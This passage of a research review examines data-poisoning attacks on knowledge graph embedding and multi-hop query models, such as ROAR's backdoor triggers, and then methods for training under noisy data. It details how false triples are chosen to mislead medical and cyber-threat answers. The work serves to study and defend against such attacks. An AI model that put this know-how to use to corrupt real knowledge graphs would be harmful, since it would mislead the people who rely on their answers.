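The most damaging deletions usually came from the middle of the distribution. At a budget of 10%, the largest loss of MRR from deletions on WN18RR ranged from 14.7% to 37.3%, depending on the model, while additions reduced MRR by at most 14.2%. The published tables give only the strongest strategy for each case, so readers cannot tell how much using the margin improved on random deletion. On FB15k-237, the model Keci lost 12.3% of its MRR at a budget of 8% but 60.9% at 10%, which looks like the result of a failed training run. The same 60.9% appears when other models choose the deletions, so it probably comes from random deletion, the one strategy common to both experiments.

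An attacker doesn't need the victim model's scores. When Memariani and colleagues instead averaged the margin ranks from several other models, the chosen deletions were about as harmful as those based on the victim's own scores. On WN18RR at 10%, the loss was even larger for DistMult (30.6% compared with 17.9%) and ComplEx (32.8% compared with 22.3%). However, the other models had trained on the complete graph, so the result doesn't show how well an attack works from a partial copy.

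The effect of adding triples depended on how plausible the model scored them. Those with low margins did the most damage, but those with the highest margins often improved the model, perhaps because many were true facts missing from the graph. Adding 2% raised ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR by as much as 15.1%. This makes it harder to lower overall accuracy without attracting attention, because the most damaging additions are those the model scores as implausible. Plausibility and concealment were explicit aims of MaSS (2023), which You and colleagues called a "model-agnostic, semantic and stealthy" poisoning attack.

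### Rules and influence at equal budgets

The comparison by Li and colleagues is the fairest test of whether rules choose better edits than influence functions, because both attacks had the same targets and one edit per target. Rules did better in three of the four deletion tests on WN18RR but worse in all four on FB15k-237. Most of these differences are between 0.01 and 0.06 in MRR. The exception is ConvE on WN18RR, where AnyBURL lowered MRR to 0.22 and influence functions left it at 0.86. Another attribution method lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.17 in the older experiments, though with different targets, so the large gap probably reflects a weakness of influence functions on this model rather than of attribution in general.

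When the attacker added triples, rules learned by AnyBURL did more damage than influence functions on WN18RR, leaving MRR at 0.81 to 0.88 compared with 0.86 to 0.97. On FB15k-237, neither method differed from random additions by more than 0.03. Rules give an attacker similar results with much less access, since AnyBURL needs only the graph, while influence functions require the victim model's parameters.

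The rule-guided attack seems to have a larger advantage in the untargeted experiments. With 10% of triples deleted, it produced the lowest Hits@10 on all seven models and both graphs. On WN18RR, attribution methods did less harm than random deletion to six of the seven models. But these methods need a target, so the researchers had to give them randomly chosen training triples, along with TransE's embeddings. The methods then deleted triples that resembled facts still in the graph, so the deleted triples may well have been redundant. The result shows that attribution transfers poorly to untargeted attacks, but it is weak evidence of how attribution performs against chosen facts.

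Nobody has directly compared attacks guided by rules with attacks guided by confidence scores. Memariani and colleagues left the rule-guided attack out of *When Confidence Turns Against You* because the attack's code was not public and it needs a separate rule-learning stage. A rough comparison with *Mind The Margins* is possible for two models, using the percentage of clean MRR lost at a 10% budget.

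| Graph | Model | Deletion: rules | Deletion: margins | Addition: rules | Addition: margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 9.3 | 17.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 7.9 | 11.2 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 14.9 | 17.9 | 37.9 | 3.6 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 13.8 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

Margin-guided attacks are more effective than rule-guided ones for deletions, but their figures are the largest among six strategies, including random deletion, while the rule-guided figures come from a single strategy. The gap for additions on WN18RR is too large for this difference to explain, and it favors the rule-guided attacks. False triples that repeat a consistent wrong rule apparently do more harm on that dataset than the same number of separately implausible ones.

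Even the direction of an attack's effect can differ between papers. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the composition attack raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR by at least 0.17. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, an adapted version lowered it from 0.415 to 0.397. Both papers measured MRR on test facts that TransE had ranked in the top ten, but the adapted attack may have targeted different facts, and the two TransE models differed before the attacks.

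## Experiments on multi-hop queries

ROAR ("reasoning over adversarial representations") is an attack on models that answer multi-hop queries. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2021 preprint, first described the attack, and Xi and colleagues presented a revised version with new experiments at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. The models under attack date from 2015 to 2020. Unlike most attackers in the single-link attacks, ROAR's attacker never sees the victim's embeddings.

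ROAR has three variants. One plants false triples, one adds misleading evidence to the queries, and one does both.

### How ROAR chooses false triples

The attacker trains a model of the same general type as the victim's on queries sampled from the surrogate graph. The attacker then searches for entity vectors that would produce the desired answers, and then for triples that would lead to those vectors. Starting with the vectors makes the search feasible because the attacker can adjust them in small steps, whereas a triple is either in the graph or not.

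In the first stage, the attacker adjusts only the vectors of the trigger's anchor and its neighbours. The aim is to minimise a loss with two parts:

average distance from the target queries to the attacker's answer + λ × average distance from all other queries to their correct answers.

The first part makes the attack effective and the second keeps it inconspicuous. In the toy space, BusyBox is at (1, 2), and following "targeted by" and "mitigated by" leads to (4, 5). Let the attacker's answer, browser update, lie at (6, 5), and suppose another query that starts from BusyBox currently has a perfect answer. If BusyBox moves s units to the right, the squared distances add up to

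(2 − s)² + λs²,

which is smallest at s = 2/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 BusyBox moves 1 unit, and with λ = 3 it moves half a unit. The conflict may be milder with neural operators. The second part of the loss also averages over queries from the whole graph. Few of them start from BusyBox, so it gives those few little protection.

In the second stage, the attacker lists the plausible triples that join the anchor or one of its neighbours to another entity. A triple counts as plausible only if its relation already joins entities of the same two categories somewhere in the graph, which excludes absurd edits like those that CRIAGE produced. The attacker then applies each relation's projection operator to the adjusted vectors and measures the distance from the result to the proposed tail. If BusyBox has moved to (2, 2), applying "targeted by" gives (5, 1). Conficker at (4.8, 1) would be only 0.2 units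 away, so (BusyBox, targeted by, Conficker) gets a good score, even though it doesn't include browser update. The attacker adds the best-scoring triples, 100 by default.

For a degrading attack, the attacker replaces the first part of the loss with a reward for moving the target queries away from their correct answers. To misdirect a query, the attacker works backwards from the desired answer to find up to two extra conditions under the default budget. The combined attack alternates between adapting the false triples to the altered queries and adapting the queries to the false triples.

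### Graphs, models and test queries

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on four graphs. They built the cyber-threat graph from public vulnerability reports, the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques and the US National Vulnerability Database. The medical graph combines drug and disease databases.

| Graph | Entities | Facts | Model attacked | MRR before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats | 178,000 | 996,000 | Query2Box | 0.98 (vulnerabilities), 0.95 (mitigations) |
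| Medicine | 85,000 | 5,646,000 | GQE | 0.76 (diagnoses), 0.71 (treatments) |
| Freebase | 15,000 | 620,000 | KG2E | 0.56 |
| WordNet | 41,000 | 93,000 | KG2E | 0.75 |

KG2E represents each entity and relation as a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve. The budget of 100 triples is 0.1% of the WordNet facts and less than 0.002% of the medical facts. The surrogate graph contains a random 70% of the cyber-threat facts and 50% of the facts in the other graphs.

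The paper uses BusyBox only as an illustration. The trigger for mitigation queries runs from Google Chrome through a vulnerability to its mitigation, and the attacker's answer is "download new Chrome release". The trigger for treatment queries runs from sore throat through a diagnosis to a treatment, and the attacker's answer is throat lozenges. Vulnerability and diagnosis queries use the first hop of these triggers. The Freebase trigger also has one hop, and the attacker wants "Doctor of Medicine" to lead to *The Communist Manifesto*. In every case, the researchers picked an answer that the clean model ranked low.

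Each test query joins several paths. When the trigger is present, it is only one of those paths, so the attacker's answer has to outrank entities that satisfy the other conditions. In a mitigation query, the paths meet at the vulnerability, and one more hop leads to the answer. The test set had 1,800 queries with the trigger and 1,800 without it.

### What poisoning alone achieved

The next table shows how often the attacker's answer reached the top five in the backdoor tests. Xi and colleagues also adapted link-prediction attacks by Zhang and colleagues and pattern-based ones by Bhardwaj and colleagues, and gave both the same budget. The table lists the better of the two.

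| Query | No attack | Adapted link attack | False triples only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

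False triples alone put throat lozenges in the top five for 86% of the treatment queries, up from 10%. The 97% highlighted in the paper's introduction is for the combined attack. On mitigation queries, false triples raised the share from 4% to 59%. Random edits would be very unlikely to promote one preselected, low-ranked answer so often, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain these increases.

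The attacker's answer often reached the top five without ranking first. Its MRR was 0.59 on treatment queries and 0.41 on mitigation queries. Combined with the Hits@5 figures, this means that it ranked first for between 27% and 52% of treatment queries and between 9% and 37% of mitigation queries. A doctor who reads the top five answers would usually see throat lozenges, but a program that acts on the first answer would often act on a different one.

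ROAR did much better than the adapted link attacks. Xi and colleagues say this is because those attacks only pull the anchor towards the attacker's answer and don't take into account the queries in which the trigger occurs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the original attacks had a different purpose.

In the degrading tests, the measure is how often the correct answer stayed in the top five.

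| Query | No attack | Adapted link attack | False triples only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Mitigation | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Treatment | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Freebase | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| WordNet | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

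Poisoning did less harm here, especially to treatment queries, where Hits@5 fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. On vulnerability and mitigation queries, most of the harm from the combined attack came from misleading evidence. For mitigation queries, MRR fell more sharply than Hits@5, from 0.72 to 0.29, because many correct answers dropped from first place but stayed in the top five.

The degrading tests lack the random-addition baseline that was important in the single-link experiments. The weaker of the two adapted attacks gives a rough estimate of the noise. It lowered Hits@5 by at most 0.06 and did not lower it at all on treatment queries, so most of ROAR's effect is probably real.

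Xi and colleagues' experiments don't show how the false triples caused the damage. Because the attacker may attach triples to the anchor's neighbours, some of the 100 could be direct edits to the second hop. Others may have acted through shifted embeddings or corrupted training queries. Some may have had no effect, since the medical model was trained on 465,000 sampled queries. Unless the average query covered at least 12 facts, some of the 5.6 million facts were never used in training.

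In one test in the preprint, the edits were clearly indirect. The task was to predict the relation between a drug and a disease, or between a drug and a gene, from the surrounding facts. The attacker attached 400 false triples, four times the usual number, to "Nervous System", a category one hop away from the drugs. The attacker's chosen relation ranked first for 10% of the drug–disease queries, up from 0%, and for 7% of the drug–gene queries, up from 4%. These small effects agree with the weak results for indirect edits in the single-link experiments, though the model and task were different.

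### Harm to other queries

When Xi and colleagues planted only false triples, MRR and Hits@5 on queries without the trigger fell only slightly, by at most 0.05, with no measurable drop on diagnosis queries. The paper's text says the loss was less than 0.05, but its table includes two drops of exactly 0.05. The adapted link attacks lowered MRR on queries without the trigger by up to 0.12, probably because they were not designed to protect those queries.

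A small drop in the average can hide damage to other queries that start from the trigger's anchor, such as questions about Google Chrome's vendor or versions. Such queries must be rare in a sample of 1,800 queries from a graph with 178,000 entities. If 1% of the sample lost its correct answers completely, the average would fall by only about 0.01. A useful further test would measure performance on queries that share the trigger's anchor but not its full path.

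### The number and length of paths

Xi and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the number of paths in a query increased and strengthened as the longest path grew. In the 2023 paper, they tested this with the combined attack on cyber-threat queries, so the results can't show how either factor affects poisoning alone. The preprint reports results for poisoning alone on an earlier version of the cyber-threat graph, again with Query2Box. The trigger in that experiment is a one-hop path from the Android operating system to a vulnerability. The table lists the MRR of the attacker's answer, which started at zero, and the fall in the MRR of the correct answer under a degrading attack.

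| Paths in the query | Longest path | MRR of the attacker's answer (backdoor) | Fall in MRR (degrading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 hop | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2 hops | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3 hops | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 hop | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2 hops | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3 hops | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 1 hop | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 2 hops | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 3 hops | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Extra paths protected the queries against a backdoor. Among queries with only one-hop paths, MRR for the attacker's answer fell from 0.51 with three paths to 0.23 with seven. The researchers explain that each path is a constraint on the answer, so a query with more constraints is harder to disturb locally. Results on clean data support this. Luus and colleagues report that Query2Box scored 32.4 on Freebase queries with two intersecting paths and 45.3 on those with three, while GQE's score rose from 29.8 to 41.1.

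The protection against a degrading attack was much weaker. MRR fell by 0.35 with three one-hop paths and by 0.31 with seven. This is expected, since a degrading attack needs to damage only one branch. Protection appeared stronger on the preprint's second measure, NDCG@5, which rates the quality of the top five answers. The fall in NDCG@5 halved from 0.24 to 0.12.

The combined attack almost removed the benefit of extra paths. In the preprint, its backdoor MRR was still 0.94 on queries with seven one-hop paths. The misleading evidence can add paths that point to the attacker's answer, so the genuine paths outnumber the corrupted ones by less.

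The effect of path length is harder to explain. According to both papers, errors accumulate along a long path, so the path constrains the answer less and a short trigger dominates the query. Other work gives some support to the claim that errors accumulate. Luus and colleagues tested the same two models on Freebase, and scores fell between two-hop and three-hop queries, from 24.0 to 18.6 for Query2Box and from 21.3 to 15.5 for GQE. *Counting Still Counts* finds a similar decline in newer models and suggests that errors propagate along the path. Combining a neural model with a simple method that counts matching paths helped most on long chains there.

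Accumulated error is probably not the main cause, because it should make the clean model do much worse on queries with long paths. In the preprint, the clean model's MRR on three-path queries fell only from 0.59 when every path had one hop to 0.52 when the longest had two or three. The attacker's gain was much larger, from 0.51 to 0.78, and did not continue past two hops.

Long paths may be less specific. The preprint's graph contains 18,587 vulnerabilities but only 150 types of software weakness, an average of about 124 vulnerabilities per type. A two-hop path from an attack pattern reaches vulnerabilities through their weaknesses, so even a perfect model could rule out little with it. A third hop back to an attack technique still goes through the same weaknesses, which might explain why it gave the attacker almost nothing more. The experiments can't separate low specificity from accumulated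 error, and both could contribute.

### Longer triggers

Lengthening the trigger itself, by contrast, made both false triples and misleading evidence less effective. In the 2023 paper, the researchers replaced Google Chrome as the trigger with either an attack pattern, which is two hops from a vulnerability, or an attack technique, which is three hops away. Mitigation queries add one hop to each. The combined attack weakened less, with a Hits@5 of at least 0.44 for the longest triggers in the backdoor tests.

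Xi and colleagues attribute the decline to distance, because the false triples cluster around the anchor and have less influence farther along the path to the answer. In the TransE calculation, longer paths also have less weight in the query. A trigger is therefore stronger the shorter it is relative to the query's other paths, so the two findings about length don't contradict each other.

However, the test used only one trigger for each length, and changing the length also changed the anchor, its relations and its degree. For example, Google Chrome is a single product, while an attack pattern applies to weaknesses in many products. Any of these differences could have weakened the attack.

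Mitigation queries have the same anchor as vulnerability queries but add one hop. With false triples alone, Hits@5 for the attacker's answer rose by 0.50 on vulnerability queries and 0.55 on mitigation queries, so the extra hop didn't weaken the attack. It did in the preprint, where MRR rose by 0.53 on vulnerability queries but only 0.29 on mitigation queries. The extra hop comes after all the paths have met, so it lengthens the genuine paths as well as the trigger. Its effect may depend mostly on which relation it follows.

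### One-to-one and one-to-many relations

On the medical graph, the same extra hop strengthened the backdoor attack but weakened the degrading attack. The backdoor raised Hits@5 by 0.35 on diagnosis queries and by 0.76 on treatment queries, which have the extra hop, while the degrading attack lowered it by 0.22 and 0.10 respectively.

Xi and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the graphs. A treatment connects to 16.2 diagnoses on average, while a mitigation connects to 0.64 vulnerabilities. If an attack makes the model infer the wrong throat infection, the treatment answer is still correct when both infections are treated with the same drug. Similarly, CQD named the right international organisations for Thomas Aquinas after choosing the wrong country. Shared treatments also help a backdoor, because many wrong diagnoses can lead to the attacker's treatment.

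The explanation fits both medical results, and the adapted link attacks offer some further support. One of them raised the Hits@5 of the attacker's treatment to 0.36 but had no effect on mitigation queries. But the comparison involves only two graphs, which also differ in model, trigger and density. The average of 0.64 vulnerabilities per mitigation shows only that at least 36% of mitigations have none. It doesn't establish the researchers' claim that most have exactly one. In the preprint's version of the graph, mitigations had about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average and vulnerabilities had about 6.8 mitigations, so the relation was far from one-to-one. A better test would compare treatments with many and few diagnoses within the same graph and model.

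### What the attacker needs to know

The attacks often worked even with an incomplete surrogate graph. In the backdoor attack on the commonsense graphs, cutting the share of the victim's facts in the surrogate from 100% to 50% lowered Hits@5 by less than 0.15. Success dropped sharply once the share fell below about 30% on the medical and commonsense graphs, or 50% on the cyber-threat graph. For poisoning alone on Freebase, the drop was more than 0.39.

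A surrogate that is missing some of the facts is missing a larger share of the paths. An attacker with a random half of the facts has about a quarter of the two-hop paths, and one with 30% of the facts has only 9%. A random sample also favours the attacker, because it includes some facts about almost every well-connected entity and none that conflict with the victim's graph. An attacker who builds a surrogate from public reports might know a lot about Google Chrome and nothing about a company's private data. Xi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also collect facts by sending many simple queries to a public interface, but they left this for later work.

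Knowing the victim's model type mattered more for poisoning. By default, the attacker's surrogate model differed from the victim only in details such as the number of layers in each operator. In a harder test, the attacker used a GQE surrogate to plan the attack on a Query2Box victim for the cyber-threat graph, and a Query2Box surrogate to plan the attack on a GQE victim for the medical graph. The table shows the increase in Hits@5 for the attacker's answer.

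| Query | False triples, same type of model | False triples, different type | Combined attack, different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Mitigation | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Diagnosis | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The researchers conclude that ROAR transfers across models, especially when it uses misleading evidence, but the table supports a weaker conclusion for false triples alone. When these were planned on the wrong type of model, the attack lost more than half of its effect on three of the four query types. In the degrading tests, they lowered Hits@5 by only 0.03 to 0.12. Differences in vector size and network depth mattered much less. When the researchers varied these, the rise in backdoor MRR on vulnerability queries stayed between 0.48 and 0.50, compared with 0.53 for a matching model.

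Missing entities gave only limited protection. An analyst may ask about a new threat whose vulnerability isn't in the graph yet, so the model has to approximate the missing step. To simulate this, Xi and colleagues deleted 25% of the vulnerabilities and diagnoses and asked queries that depended on them. False triples still raised Hits@5 for the attacker's answer by 0.50 on mitigation queries and 0.61 on treatment queries, compared with 0.55 and 0.76 on the complete graphs. MRR rose by 0.11 less than on the complete graphs for both query types. The researchers call the difference marginal and suggest that similar vulnerabilities share mitigations, which would let the model and the attacker approximate the missing step in the same way.

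### Why 200 false triples did worse than 100

More false triples didn't always help the attacker. In the budget experiment, which used the combined attack, 50 to 100 false triples and one or two pieces of misleading evidence gave nearly the best results. In the backdoor tests, 200 false triples did worse. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the greedy search, which scores each triple without accounting for how the triples interact. The triples chosen later also fit the planned vectors less well.

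An invented example shows how this can happen. The anchor has 50 genuine facts that hold it at 0 on a line, and the attacker wants to move it to 1. The first 50 false triples imply position 1 and move the mean to 0.5. The next 50 imply 0.9 and raise the mean to 95/150 = 0.63. The attacker has then used up the good candidates, so another 100 triples imply only 0.4 and pull the mean back to 135/250 = 0.54. Any triple that implies a position below the current mean undoes part of the attack, and a search that took earlier choices into account could stop before adding such triples.

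The example suggests that the best budget depends on the anchor's degree and on how many plausible triples are available. The paper doesn't report the degree of Google Chrome or the other anchors, so the range of 50 to 100 is a poor guide to other targets.

### How many links the queries really test

In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted the links that a model has to predict to answer queries in the standard test sets drawn from FB15k-237 and NELL-995. For each pair of a query and a correct answer, they found the route to the answer with the fewest missing links. A "full-inference" pair requires the model to predict every link on that route, while a "partial-inference" pair has at least one link in the training graph.

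| Shape (FB15k-237) | One link to predict | Every link to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 2p | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| 3p | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| 2i | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 3i | 91.6% | 0.2% |
| pi | 86.8% | 0.2% |
| ip | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The remaining pairs fall in between. The figures are similar on NELL-995, except that only 49.5% of the pi pairs reduce to a single link.

Models do much worse when more links are missing. QTO, which searches through candidate entities as CQD does, has an overall MRR of 15.6% on the three-hop queries from FB15k-237. It scores 15.8% when one link is missing, 4.5% when two are, and 5.0% when all three are. The overall average is therefore almost no guide to performance on the harder queries. On new test sets that weight each level of difficulty equally, QTO's MRR on three-way intersections is 10.1%, compared with 54.6% on the old ones.

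Gregucci and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how researchers split the graph, usually by hiding a random sample of links. Most links stay visible, so a path rarely has more than one hidden link. Gregucci and colleagues also built a test set from ICEWS18, a graph of dated events, using the earliest 80% of the links for training and later ones for testing. On this test set, QTO's MRR is 2.6% for two-hop queries and 1.4% for three-hop queries.

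This critique of the benchmarks doesn't apply directly to ROAR, whose designers wrote their own queries. For the preprint, they removed a random half of the facts that the test queries rely on. A two-hop path would then lose both links a quarter of the time, one link half the time, and neither a quarter of the time. For the 2023 paper, Xi and colleagues say they removed the relevant facts before training, which suggests that every link was missing.

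In that case, the clean model's accuracy is surprising. Query2Box reached an MRR of 0.98 on vulnerability queries, far above the scores newer models get on full-inference benchmark queries. Having several paths helps, but the graph may also contain the hidden facts in other forms. A vulnerability is linked to a product, its versions and its vendor, so a model can infer the link to the product from the link to a version. Neither ROAR paper breaks down its results by the number of links the model had to infer. The experiments therefore show that false triples can change the answers to multi-hop queries, but not how much of the effect depends on chaining predictions.

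### Replications and newer models

All the attack results come from one research group. The preprint and the 2023 paper share most of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be. Their results also differ in places. In the preprint, misleading evidence alone could produce a backdoor in the drug tests but not in the cyber-threat tests. In the 2023 paper, misleading evidence beat false triples in every backdoor test, including those on cyber threats. Between the papers, the group had changed the search so that it starts from the attacker's answer. The main 2023 experiments use six triggers, one for each type of query, and a different anchor or answer could give quite different numbers. An arXiv search for attacks on multi-hop queries found only these two papers, though a single search could have missed a replication.

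Studies of newer models have used clean data, with no planted false triples. Gregucci and colleagues and *Counting Still Counts* both tested QTO, GNN-QE, CQD, ConE (which represents queries as cones) and UltraQuery, which can answer queries on graphs it wasn't trained on. These models differ enough from Query2Box and GQE that ROAR's success rates can't be assumed to apply to them, especially since false triples lost much of their effect even when transferred between those two.

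Some newer designs could make the attacker's task easier. QTO looks up recorded links in the training graph when it answers a query. Gregucci and colleagues built a simpler system of this kind, CQD-Hybrid, which gives every link in the training graph the maximum score. This raised CQD's MRR on three-hop Freebase queries from 7.8% to 11.0%. But planted triples get the maximum score too. If the graph already records that Mirai targets BusyBox, an attacker needs to add only one triple, (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update), to give both links on the false path the maximum score, and doesn't need a surrogate model. Browser update then ties with the answers whose links are all in the graph and ranks above any answer that depends on a predicted link.

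## Experiments with random errors and noise-tolerant training

Extraction programs and volunteers also add false triples to knowledge graphs by mistake. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) calls resistance to such errors non-adversarial robustness, to distinguish it from resistance to attacks. Researchers usually test it by corrupting a random share of the training triples, from 1% to 40% in most of the studies below, and measuring accuracy on the whole test set. This gives the average damage, whereas an attack experiment measures the damage that a few chosen triples do to selected facts or queries, which can be far greater. ROAR's 100 false triples changed the top five answers to most of the Freebase queries with the trigger, while 100 random errors in a graph of that size would hardly change the model's average accuracy.

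### How accuracy falls as errors increase

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?*, built three noisy versions of FB15k that later studies reuse. They randomly replaced the head or tail of genuine triples and added the results to the training set, keeping the originals. Each replacement had to appear elsewhere in the same position with the same relation, so a simple type check would not catch the errors. For example, (Jane Austen, write, Hamlet) could enter the data, but (Soccer, write, Hamlet) could not.

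The three datasets add 46,408, 93,782 and 187,925 false triples to the 483,142 genuine ones. Papers describe them as having 10%, 20% and 40% noise, measured relative to the number of genuine triples. At the highest level, false triples therefore make up 28% of the training set.

TransE's Hits@10 fell from 64.7% on the clean graph to 59.8%, 56.3% and 51.8% as false triples were added. With more than a quarter of its training data false, the model still kept four fifths of its accuracy. The first 46,408 false triples lowered Hits@10 by 4.9 percentage points, more than the 4.5 points lost to the last 94,143.

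Some models are much more fragile. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, used the same datasets and built noisy versions of FB15k-237 in the same way. On FB15k, raising the noise from 10% to 40% cut DistMult's MRR from 0.435 to 0.251. The MRR of RotatE, which represents each relation as a rotation, fell only from 0.771 to 0.726. On FB15k-237 the losses were much closer, at 13% for DistMult and 9% for RotatE. So a model's tolerance on one graph does not reliably predict its tolerance on another.

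*CausE* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) tested lower error rates, from 1% to 10%, with DistMult and ComplEx on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. The errors replaced genuine triples instead of being added to them, so each one also removed a fact. The paper's plots show performance declining gradually, as it did with Memariani and colleagues' random replacements.

CausE gives each entity and relation two vectors, one meant to hold reliable regularities and the other misleading ones. Training pushes the first vector to score true triples above false ones and the second to score both alike. The sum of the two must also predict correctly, so the first has to work despite interference from the second. Models with CausE scored higher than the plain models at the plotted noise levels, but they also scored higher on clean FB15k-237, where CausE raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.278 to 0.324 and DistMult's from 0.281 to 0.298.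 Higher scores under noise may therefore reflect a better model in general, and only a slower decline as noise increases would show tolerance to errors.

### Giving doubtful triples less weight

Xie, Liu and colleagues designed their datasets to test CKRL, a version of TransE that gives each training triple a confidence C. With E for the TransE distance and γ for the margin, it minimises the sum of

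C(h, r, t) · max(0, γ + E(h, r, t) − E(h′, r′, t′))

over the training triples, where (h′, r′, t′) is a negative sample. A triple with low confidence pulls less on the vectors.

The main part of the confidence depends on how well the triple fits the current embedding. It starts at 1. The program multiplies it by 0.9 whenever the triple fails to beat its negative sample by the margin, and otherwise adds 0.0001, up to a maximum of 1.

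With a margin of 1, if the false triple (BusyBox, targeted by, Conficker) has a distance of 1.8 and its negative sample has a distance of 2.0, the loss is 1 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 0.8. After ten failures, the triple's confidence is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the same distances contribute only 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 to the loss. Confidence falls much faster than it recovers, since a single drop from 1 to 0.9 takes 1,000 successes to reverse. At these rates, even a genuine triple that fails one comparison in 100 would settle at a confidence of about 0.1.

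CKRL can also look for paths of one or two steps that join the head to the tail. A path counts for more if it leads to few other entities and if its relations usually accompany the relation in question. For example, a path from Maria through her birthplace to Greece supports the claim that she is Greek. Path evidence helped CKRL find false triples but hardly changed its link prediction results.

Using fit alone, CKRL recovered about 40% of the Hits@10 that TransE had lost at each noise level. This estimate assumes that CKRL has no advantage on clean data, which cannot be determined from the published results. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues ran both models with larger vectors (100 dimensions instead of 50), most of the benefit disappeared. The table gives Hits@10 in per cent.

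| Noise level | TransE, original test | CKRL, original test | TransE, later test | CKRL, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| 20% | 56.3 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
| 40% | 51.8 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 56.6 |

At 40% noise, CKRL's gain over plain TransE shrank from 5.1 points to 0.9, mostly because TransE improved by 3.9 points while CKRL's score barely changed. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

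*Embedding Learning with Triple Trustiness on Noisy Knowledge Graph* (Zhao, Feng and Gallinari, 2019) presents TransT, which takes its weights from information outside the triples. One weight measures whether the types of the head and tail suit the relation. The other compares keywords from the two entities' descriptions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first weight fails when a false triple has the right types, such as the claim that Donald Trump was born in Hawaii. The noisy FB15k datasets consist of errors of roughly this kind, so TransT presumably relies heavily on the descriptions to detect them. Zhao and colleagues report that TransT beat every baseline on all three datasets.

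### Selecting triples and combining models

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues argue that a program should keep a true triple in full and drop a false one completely. Their method trains a small decision rule, or agent, for each relation. The agent goes through the relation's triples and decides whether to keep each one, based on the vectors of its head, relation and tail and on the average vectors of the triples kept so far. The embedding model then trains on the selection, and the agent receives the reward

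average score of the kept triples + α × share of triples kept.

Without the second term, the agents kept only a few high-scoring triples, which left the model with too little training data. Agents for similar relations share some of their parameters, which helped on both Freebase graphs but not on WN18RR, where the relations have less in common.

The next table gives MRR on the noisy versions of FB15k-237. NoiGAN is an earlier method in which one network generates convincing false triples and another learns to distinguish them from true ones.

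| Model | Plain, 10% noise | Plain, 40% noise | NoiGAN, 40% noise | Agents, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.221 | 0.192 | 0.199 | 0.226 |
| DistMult | 0.202 | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.201 |
| ConvE | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| RotatE | 0.301 | 0.273 | 0.289 | 0.302 |

With the agents, each model did about as well at 40% noise as the plain model did at 10%. The agents helped less on FB15k, especially with DistMult. At 40% noise, they raised its MRR only from 0.251 to 0.283, far below the plain model's 0.435 at 10%. These results start at 10% noise, so we can't tell how much of the clean accuracy the agents restored. The researchers tuned the settings on a validation set without added errors, and for DistMult they lowered α as the noise increased. Someone with a poisoned graph wouldn't know the error rate or which validation facts to trust.

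An ensemble combines the scores of several models. In *Adaptive knowledge subgraph ensemble for robust and trustworthy knowledge graph completion*, Wan, Du and colleagues (2019) train each model on a different part of the graph. According to Sharma and colleagues, Wan's team samples the parts by random walks, weights each model by its uncertainty, and finds that the ensemble clearly outperforms single models on noisy graphs.

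Training each model in an ensemble on part of the graph does not by itself reduce the average effect of a false triple. In the earlier TransE calculation, BusyBox had 9 genuine facts, and one false triple that implied a position 10 units away moved it by 1 unit. If each model is trained on a random half of those triples, half the models avoid the false one. In the others, it moves BusyBox further because fewer genuine facts offset it. The average shift across all the models is still almost exactly 1 unit. The ensemble therefore needs weights that favour the unaffected models, or a rule such as the median that ignores extreme scores.

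Later work covers entities that join the graph after training. In *S2DN*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to filter out unreliable links around these entities and to reconcile relations with similar meanings. New entities tend to have few facts, which is when a single false triple has the most influence.

### A test on multi-hop queries

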